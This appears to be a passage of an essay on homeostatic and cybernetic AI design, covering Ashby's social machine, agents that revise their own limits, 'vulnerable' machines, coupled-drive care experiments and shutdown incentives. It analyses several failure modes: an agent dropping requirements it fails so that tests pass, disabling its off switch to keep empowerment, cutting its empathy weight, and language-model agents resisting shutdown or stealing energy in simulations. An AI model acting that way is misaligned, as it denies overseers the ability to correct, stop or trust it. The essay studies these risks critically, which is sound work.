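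Two-sided limits catch some accidents. A broken thermometer that reads zero would satisfy a limit of "below 25 °C" but not a range of 18 to 25. Using several gauges catches more. Suppose the social machine needed three independent sources to agree, such as police records, hospital admissions and a household survey. If a random change had a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting each, only one change in a million would corrupt all three, and false stops would fall to about one in a thousand. This calculation fails if one change can affect all three, for instance by making people afraid to report violence to anyone.

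It is safest to keep the gauges where the agent cannot alter them. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests, a model could affect a level only by adding to it and could not alter the number it was shown, so the results give no evidence about whether a model with access to its gauges would tamper with them.

### Choosing the variables

Accurate measurements do not help if people have chosen the wrong quantities. Ashby wrote that "we" first select what we want, and his three conditions show how difficult this is. Forced labour would reduce unemployment, and a permanent curfew might reduce violence. Inflation could raise every family's income above £500 without making anyone better off. A machine that searches at random could select any of these answers, because the three conditions do not rule them out.

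People could add more conditions, such as limits on prices and on the number of people in prison. Each condition rules out some bad answers, but it also makes the search longer and increases the chance that no answer exists. If none exists, Ashby's machine would go on changing society forever. Pihlakas notes the same danger in an agent with an impossible target. The target can take all the agent's attention because it is always the furthest from being met, so the agent has to be able to abandon it.

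A small mistake in a target can have the same effect. Suppose a system has 20 units to divide between food and water, with set points of 10 for each. It gives 10 to each and loses nothing. If someone types 100 for water instead of 10, the squared formula gives an even split a loss of 90² = 8,100 points, while giving everything to water loses 80² + 10² = 6,500. The system therefore provides no food, although the same formula kept food and water balanced when the targets were correct.

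Hard limits would prevent this failure. If food must never fall below 5 units, the system has to provide at least 5, whatever the target for water is. Pihlakas is cautious about giving some targets absolute priority, because a system might then accept enormous losses in everything else for a tiny gain in the protected ones. A designer who uses hard limits therefore has to set one for every quantity whose extreme loss would be unacceptable.

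### Who may move the limits

If people are likely to choose some limits badly, someone has to be able to change them. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose "agent cybernetics", a way to build revision into AI agents, and apply it to language models that use tools over thousands of steps. Such an agent can gradually drift from its task as its working text fills with error messages and old plans. A programming agent, for instance, may focus on passing the next test and neglect the program's purpose.

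Wang and colleagues propose two loops. The fast one keeps the agent's current goal within a viability region. Every 20 to 50 steps, it repeats the original instructions and lists what the agent has finished, what it still has to do and which requirements are failing. This might reduce the kind of drift seen in *BioBlue*, though the proposal includes no experiments. The slow loop starts if the same requirements are still failing after several of these reviews. It can reformulate the goal, divide it into smaller goals or refer the problem to a human. Wang and colleagues say current systems mostly lack this second loop.

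The new proposal is presented as a version of Ashby's ultrastability, but its slow loop changes the viability region itself, whereas Ashby's changes an animal's settings and leaves its limits alone. A kitten that keeps burning itself tries new ways of behaving towards fires, but does not change the temperature at which its skin burns. Under the new proposal, an agent that repeatedly fails a test could succeed by dropping the requirement that the test checks. In Ashby's example of a society, a machine that could not get unemployment below 150,000 could raise the limit to 200,000 and stop.

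Repeated failure to meet a limit may mean that the agent is behaving badly, that a gauge is faulty or that nobody could meet the limit. Only the last is a good reason to change the limit, and the agent may be a poor judge of which applies, because deciding that the limit is impossible makes its task easier. Wang and colleagues recognise part of this problem in their design for research agents, which requires the system to distinguish a new question that the evidence supports from one that merely suits the way the search has been going. The agent must also justify the change and get "explicit confirmation", but they do not specify from whom.

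If an agent needs a human's approval for destructive computer commands, such as deleting files, however confident it is, it should also need approval to drop a requirement, which can do as much damage. The agent could report that it cannot meet a limit, explain why and suggest a new one. It would then keep to the old limit or stop work until someone with authority over the limit had decided.

Wang and colleagues warn that human approval can become a bottleneck. Letting the agent tighten limits by itself and ask only before loosening them would reduce the number of requests. But tightening one limit can also do harm if it makes another limit harder to meet. If the machine raised the minimum family income from £500 to £600, some employers might dismiss workers they could no longer afford, and unemployment might rise above its limit.

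Human control also raises the question of which humans should have it. A government that could raise the limit on unemployment whenever the machine failed to meet it would have little reason to find out why it failed. Unemployed people would want a say in whether to raise the limit, and so would the taxpayers who might have to pay to keep the old one. Ashby's "we" includes all of them, but he gave no method for settling their disagreements.

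## Giving an AI system a survival of its own

The limits in Ashby's social machine protect people, and the machine is not harmed if it fails to maintain those limits. Some researchers want to build AI systems that have essential variables of their own and would break down if they neglected them. They expect such a system to look after itself sensibly and to care about others that can also break down. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

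### Machines that can be harmed

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed machines of this kind in a 2019 paper on homeostasis and soft robotics. They doubted that an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders so narrowly that it endangers itself and can't carry out later ones. In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) gives the example of an agent that recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid one that attacks it. This agent lacks "self-concern", a tendency to restore the states it needs to keep going. Sims does not take this to involve beliefs or self-awareness.

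*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) calls an agent vulnerable if its internal condition affects its ability to regulate that condition. For example, a robot is vulnerable if its motors weaken as its battery runs down, because reaching a charger becomes harder as its need for one grows. A designer could add an instruction to avoid dogs, but that would not by itself create this dependence.

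Ordinary software is hard to make vulnerable because anyone can copy it to another computer. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, recommend machines whose programs cannot be separated from their hardware, so that what a machine has learned disappears when the hardware fails. Such machines can save power by computing inside their memory. In a conventional computer, moving data between separate memory chips and the processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. Ororbia and Friston also think that intelligent behaviour is closely connected to surviving in surroundings that could destroy the system.

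If cutting the power also erased everything a machine had learned, a shutdown would destroy the agent, as a flat battery destroys Schwitzgebel's robot. An agent that aimed to survive would then lose more by being shut down.

### From vulnerability to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that vulnerability can lead an agent to care about others. Their argument has five steps:

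1. An agent's sensors, its limbs and its way of choosing actions are all part of the world, so events in the world can damage them.
2. Unless the agent acts to prevent it, it drifts towards terminal states, in which it can no longer do anything.
3. To stay out of terminal states for a long time, it should keep as many futures as possible open and under its control.
4. Other agents can widen or narrow those futures, and co-operation often widens them for everyone.
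5. An agent that is part of its world has no fixed boundary, so it may come to treat others it can rely on as part of itself.

The third step uses a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action A determines the state S that follows. It is the largest value that the mutual information

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

can take for any way of choosing actions. An agent that can reach any one of eight states at will has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so its empowerment is zero.

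The first two steps describe any agent that its designers have made vulnerable. The third goes beyond survival as Ashby defined it. Christov-Moore and colleagues start from homeostasis, but in this step the agent maximises empowerment, which has no upper limit. An animal well inside its viability kernel can rest, but this agent always has something to gain from more control.

Co-operation, the fourth step, depends on what each side has to offer. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent can gain options in the short term by restricting others, but argue that this often leaves it worse off later. That seems right when the partners need each other, but a robot needs electricity and spare parts, while people need crops and clean air. Both would benefit from a working power grid, but the robot would have no use for a wheat field and might benefit more from covering the land with solar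 panels.

The fifth step is the least secure. An agent that extends its self to whatever it can predict and rely on might treat a person as a driver treats a car, maintaining it carefully but scrapping it for a better one. One use that Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind is care for the elderly. A patient with dementia is hard to predict and does little to widen a robot's options, so the argument gives the robot less reason to care for that patient than for people who need less help.

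Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect vulnerable agents to be cautious, because an agent that can die has to learn that some mistakes are permanent. This caution would be valuable in a powerful system, but the agent learns to avoid losses that reduce its own options. It would hesitate to burn down the building that houses its charger, but would not have the same reason to spare a forest it never used.

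### Values for something that can value

Kiefer (2025) makes a similar proposal in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, but argues for it differently. Kiefer wants AI systems to share people's values, because a system that only acts as if it shares them might behave very differently in new circumstances. A system can share values only if it values something, so designers should ask whether an AI system can have values before asking how to give it good ones.

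Kiefer thinks that today's software cannot have a survival of its own. In Kiefer's view, living things get their motivation from the random fluctuations of their own matter, and their physical processes and their thinking are the same thing. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations to run its program exactly, so a software agent follows whatever its program rewards and has no reason to do otherwise. Kiefer's example is a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because its program rewards it for seeing no mess.

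Kiefer acknowledges that people also take these shortcuts, for instance by using drugs that stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, and attributes the ability to resist such shortcuts to the open-endedness that comes from random fluctuations. A simpler explanation is that people have several goals at once. A parent may avoid heroin for the sake of a child, and a software agent with several needs could also have reasons to avoid a shortcut that served only one of them.

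Replacing a program's random-number generator with noise from its hardware would be a first step towards what Kiefer wants. It is hard to see why this would change the program's motives, since good artificial random numbers have the same statistics as natural ones. Kiefer would answer that in an animal such noise is present throughout the system. But that doesn't explain why noise throughout a system would produce values when noise in one component doesn't.

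Even if Kiefer is right about what valuing requires, a machine could value something without valuing what people value. Kiefer's account also implies that plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, which Kiefer admits shows the limits of the idea. Kiefer expects designers to instil particular values through the machine's initial design or through methods people use on one another, such as education, but education and similar methods often fail with people.

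Kiefer also responds to the worry that such a machine would put its own survival first. He argues that life in general tends towards change, and that clinging to one's present form at any cost is typical of cancer. This view might make a machine readier to accept its own end, but it gives the machine no reason to spare anyone else, since Kiefer's simplest illustration of life is a fire, which spreads to whatever will burn.

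### Seeing a need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man tested what makes homeostatic agents help each other. They based their first simulation on experiments in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent gets food. At every step the possessor either eats or passes food to its partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

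The possessor earns homeostatic reward for reducing its drive, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Eating is always the best way to keep its own energy high, so without some further motive it should never share. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor:

| Version | Does it observe its partner's energy? | Does its partner's drive add to its own? |
|---|---|---|
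| No empathy | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

In the last two versions, the possessor's drive is

D = D_possessor + w D_partner,

where w, the strength of the coupling, is 0.5. The partner's hunger therefore raises the possessor's drive by half as much as its own hunger does.

Possessors in the first two versions did not learn to share, and their runs stayed short. In the other two, both agents survived for long periods. The possessor with affective empathy couldn't observe when its partner was hungry, so it passed food often, whatever its partner's condition. The possessor with full empathy passed food mainly when its partner's energy was low.

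The second simulation is a corridor with five positions, with food at one end and the partner at the other. The possessor has to fetch the food and then either eat it or carry it to its partner. In the third, both agents can move around an open field and feed each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move, and occasional accidents lower a healthy agent's energy to that level. Its partner then has about 300 steps to feed it before its energy reaches −1 and the run ends. In both simulations, agents helped only when their drives were coupled. In an example Yoshida and Man show from the open field, one agent fetched food for an immobile partner, which could then move again.

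So far the simulation had given the possessor its partner's exact energy. In a further test, the possessor had to infer it from an "expression", five numbers calculated from an agent's energy with a fixed formula that was the same for both agents. The possessor learned to decode its own energy from its own expressions, then applied this decoder to its partner's. The table gives the average length of runs in the corridor, in steps. Where there are two figures, Yoshida and Man tested showing the possessor its partner's condition in two ways, as the expression itself and as the decoded energy.

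| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full empathy | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

An agent in the corridor uses 0.003 units of energy per step, so a partner that starts at its set point of zero and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps. The possessors with cognitive empathy therefore seem to have given their partners almost nothing. Coupled possessors kept their partners alive much longer even with an untrained decoder, a result Yoshida and Man had not expected and could not fully explain.

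Observing a partner did not by itself lead agents to help. This is unsurprising, because an agent without coupling gains nothing from its partner's health. The more informative result is that coupled agents learned to carry food, rescue each other and read each other's condition without being told to.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these experiments in support of their theory, but the experiments support it only partly. In every simulation, one agent's death ended the run for both, yet this did not lead the uncoupled agents to help. Agents cared for their partner only where the designers had written the partner's needs into the agent's drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe a simulation in which an agent maximises the variety of its future states and actions. The agent gave up some of its freedom to let a pet move more, although it had no explicit goal of helping. But this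 happened when the pet's states were among those the agent represented, so the pet's variety could count as the agent's own.

The experiments were not a fair test of whether care can arise from vulnerability alone. An agent at its set points loses no homeostatic reward when a run ends, so it lost nothing when its partner died. The agents also gave little weight to the distant future. In the field, an agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, but a reward 500 steps away had less than 1 per cent of its full weight. An agent that looked further ahead might have kept its partner alive in case it needed rescuing itself.

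### When helping costs more

All the coupled agents had a w of 0.5, but the rules of the food-sharing game make it possible to calculate what weaker coupling would do. Let p be the chance that high energy drops to low in one step. Suppose the possessor observes its partner's energy, and passes food only when its partner's energy is low and its own is high. In the long run, the possessor's energy is low for p²/(1 + p) of the time and its partner's for p/(1 + p). If it never shares, its own energy is always high and its partner's ends up permanently low. Sharing therefore costs the possessor p²/(1 + p) of its time and saves its partner 1/(1 + p), so it reduces the combined drive when

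w > p².

With Yoshida and Man's p of 0.1, any w above 0.01 makes sharing worthwhile. Even very weak coupling would produce care in their game, because the possessor loses so little by helping. If p rises to 0.5, w has to exceed 0.25. With w at 0.5, sharing stops being worthwhile once p is above about 0.71. If p is 1, energy drops at every step and there is only enough food for one agent. The possessor then keeps all of it unless its partner's needs count for at least as much as its own.

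The same strength of coupling can therefore produce generous behaviour in ordinary times and none in a famine. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope to use vulnerable machines in disaster response, where supplies are likely to be short. A designer who tested such a machine only when helping required little sacrifice would learn little about how it would behave in a disaster.

An agent that could change w would have an easier way to reduce its drive than helping its partner. When the partner's energy is low, this adds about 1.5 to the drive of the agent holding the food. Setting w to zero would remove all of that at once, while passing the food exposes the agent to a 10 per cent risk of going hungry itself. Judged by its own drive, the agent should always set w to zero. Yoshida and Man kept w fixed, so their agents did not have this option.

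Even with w fixed, an agent might find other ways to avoid distress. If its partner's needs affected it only when the two were close, it could walk away. It could also change how its partner looked, as a care robot might by sedating a patient in pain. But in Yoshida and Man's method, the decoder learns only from the possessor's own expressions and energy, so reward never trains it to mistake a hungry partner for a healthy one.

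### A reason to stay switched on

The main objection to giving an AI system a survival of its own is that people may need to switch it off. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a drive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". Their own measure, empowerment, shows why. If the agent that can reach eight states has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off before its next action takes effect, its empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. Disabling the switch would restore the lost 0.3 bits, so an agent that maximised empowerment would have a reason to do so, even if it had no hostility towards anyone.

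Such an agent would also have a reason to compete with people for energy and materials. Like the foraging animal that never stops storing energy, it would always seek more batteries and spare parts.

A machine can have reasons to protect itself even if it places no value on its own survival, as the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008. A robot with a parcel to deliver, for example, can't do so while switched off. Researchers have since found that, in tests, some language models interfere with attempts to shut them down.

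A delivery robot has a reason to stay on only until the parcel arrives, and its owner can remove that reason sooner by giving the parcel to another robot. If a robot's basic goal is its own survival, its task never ends, and giving the task to another robot wouldn't achieve the goal. The delivery robot might wreck itself to get a parcel across a river, which the robot built to survive would refuse to do. Man and Damasio wanted to prevent that sort of recklessness, but making survival a robot's basic goal also gives it a permanent reason to resist shutdown.

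### Language models that can run out of energy

Ashby wrote in 1948 that a synthetic brain might one day explore subtleties beyond human powers. His suggestion for finding out how this would end was to "make the thing and see" (quoted in Pickering, *The Cybernetic Brain*, 2010). Several groups have now put language models in simulated worlds where an agent that runs out of energy dies.

Masumori and Ikegami, in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to control agents on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150, and the simulation removes any agent whose energy reaches zero. Agents can observe what is nearby and message each other. The researchers described the surroundings and the possible actions to the models but did not tell them to survive. According to *OpenLife* (2026),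 the work shows that pressure on resources can lead such agents to act to preserve themselves.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents also know how much energy and lifetime they have left. In one logged exchange, an agent repeatedly took energy from another. The second agent took some back, citing self-defence, and the first moved north to look for resources and avoid conflict. This shows that competition can turn into theft without any instruction to steal, but we can't tell from one exchange how often that happens.

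*OpenLife* applied the idea outside simulated worlds. Its six agents had no assigned task, but each had to earn the budget that its calls to a language model used up, and an agent with no budget left counted as dead. The agents responded by saving, waiting and changing strategy. People created accounts for them, repaired failures and made some of the system changes the agents asked for. The researchers describe the project as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

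In a more recent simulation, *The Energy Society* (2026), reasoning uses up what an agent needs to survive, whereas agents in most earlier simulations could reason at any length without this effect. An agent's survival depends on how many tokens, or pieces of text, it generates, so one that uses 1,000 tokens working out how to save 500 ends up closer to running out. Each day the agents recommend actions to one another, and each then decides independently what to do. The researchers use "survival" only as an analogy, since an agent that runs out of tokens merely stops operating.

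When a simulated agent dies, the language model controlling it is undamaged and can start controlling another agent. The model has learned from many human stories in which hungry characters look for food and threatened ones fight back, so an agent that guards its energy may be continuing such a story. Researchers could check this by keeping the rules the same but calling energy "points" and death "removal". If the agents guarded their points just as closely, the wording would be a less likely explanation. But an agent that only acts out a fight for survival could be as dangerous to people as one whose survival is really at stake.

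### Would such an agent accept correction?

Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share priorities with people. They add that a powerful agent with no stake in the world might be more dangerous than one that tries to survive. The experiments with coupled drives give some support to the idea that an agent can treat another's needs as its own, but none of those agents had to choose between its partner's needs and staying switched on.

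Designers could also give an agent needs that only people can meet. Suppose people's repairs double the number of states a robot can reach, from 8 to 16, and people will stop repairing it if it disables its off switch. If it leaves the switch working, its empowerment is 4 × (1 − q) bits, where q is the chance that people will switch it off. If it disables the switch and loses the repairs, its empowerment is 3 bits. The robot therefore has more empowerment with the switch working as long as q is below 25 per cent. But q rises when the robot does something alarming, so the arrangement fails just when people are most likely to need the switch. It also fails if the robot learns to repair itself or forces someone to repair it. *OpenLife*'s agents depended on people for repairs, but the project did not test whether this made them accept correction.

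A third approach is to define the agent's limits so that a shutdown by an authorised person does not count as a failure. The designer of a homeostatic agent has to add a penalty for death anyway, and could apply it to breakdowns but not to authorised shutdowns.

An agent that was already in trouble would still have a reason to influence the decision. If its drive is 10 and it expects to reduce that to zero, a shutdown now would deprive it of up to 10 points of reward, so it has a reason to resist. If it expects its drive to rise to 30, a shutdown would spare it a loss of up to 20 points, so it has a reason to provoke one. The designer could try to cancel both incentives by giving the agent, at shutdown, the reward it expected from continuing to run. The agent would then be indifferent to being switched off, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working or report a fault in it.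 None of the experiments described here tested an agent with limits of this kind.

Such an exemption would leave much of the argument for care intact, since the agent would still need others to help it avoid breaking down. The exemption is harder to combine with empowerment. An agent can do nothing after an authorised shutdown or a breakdown, so its empowerment is zero in both cases. If maximising empowerment is the agent's basic drive, its designer needs a separate rule that overrides that drive whenever an authorised person tries to shut it down.
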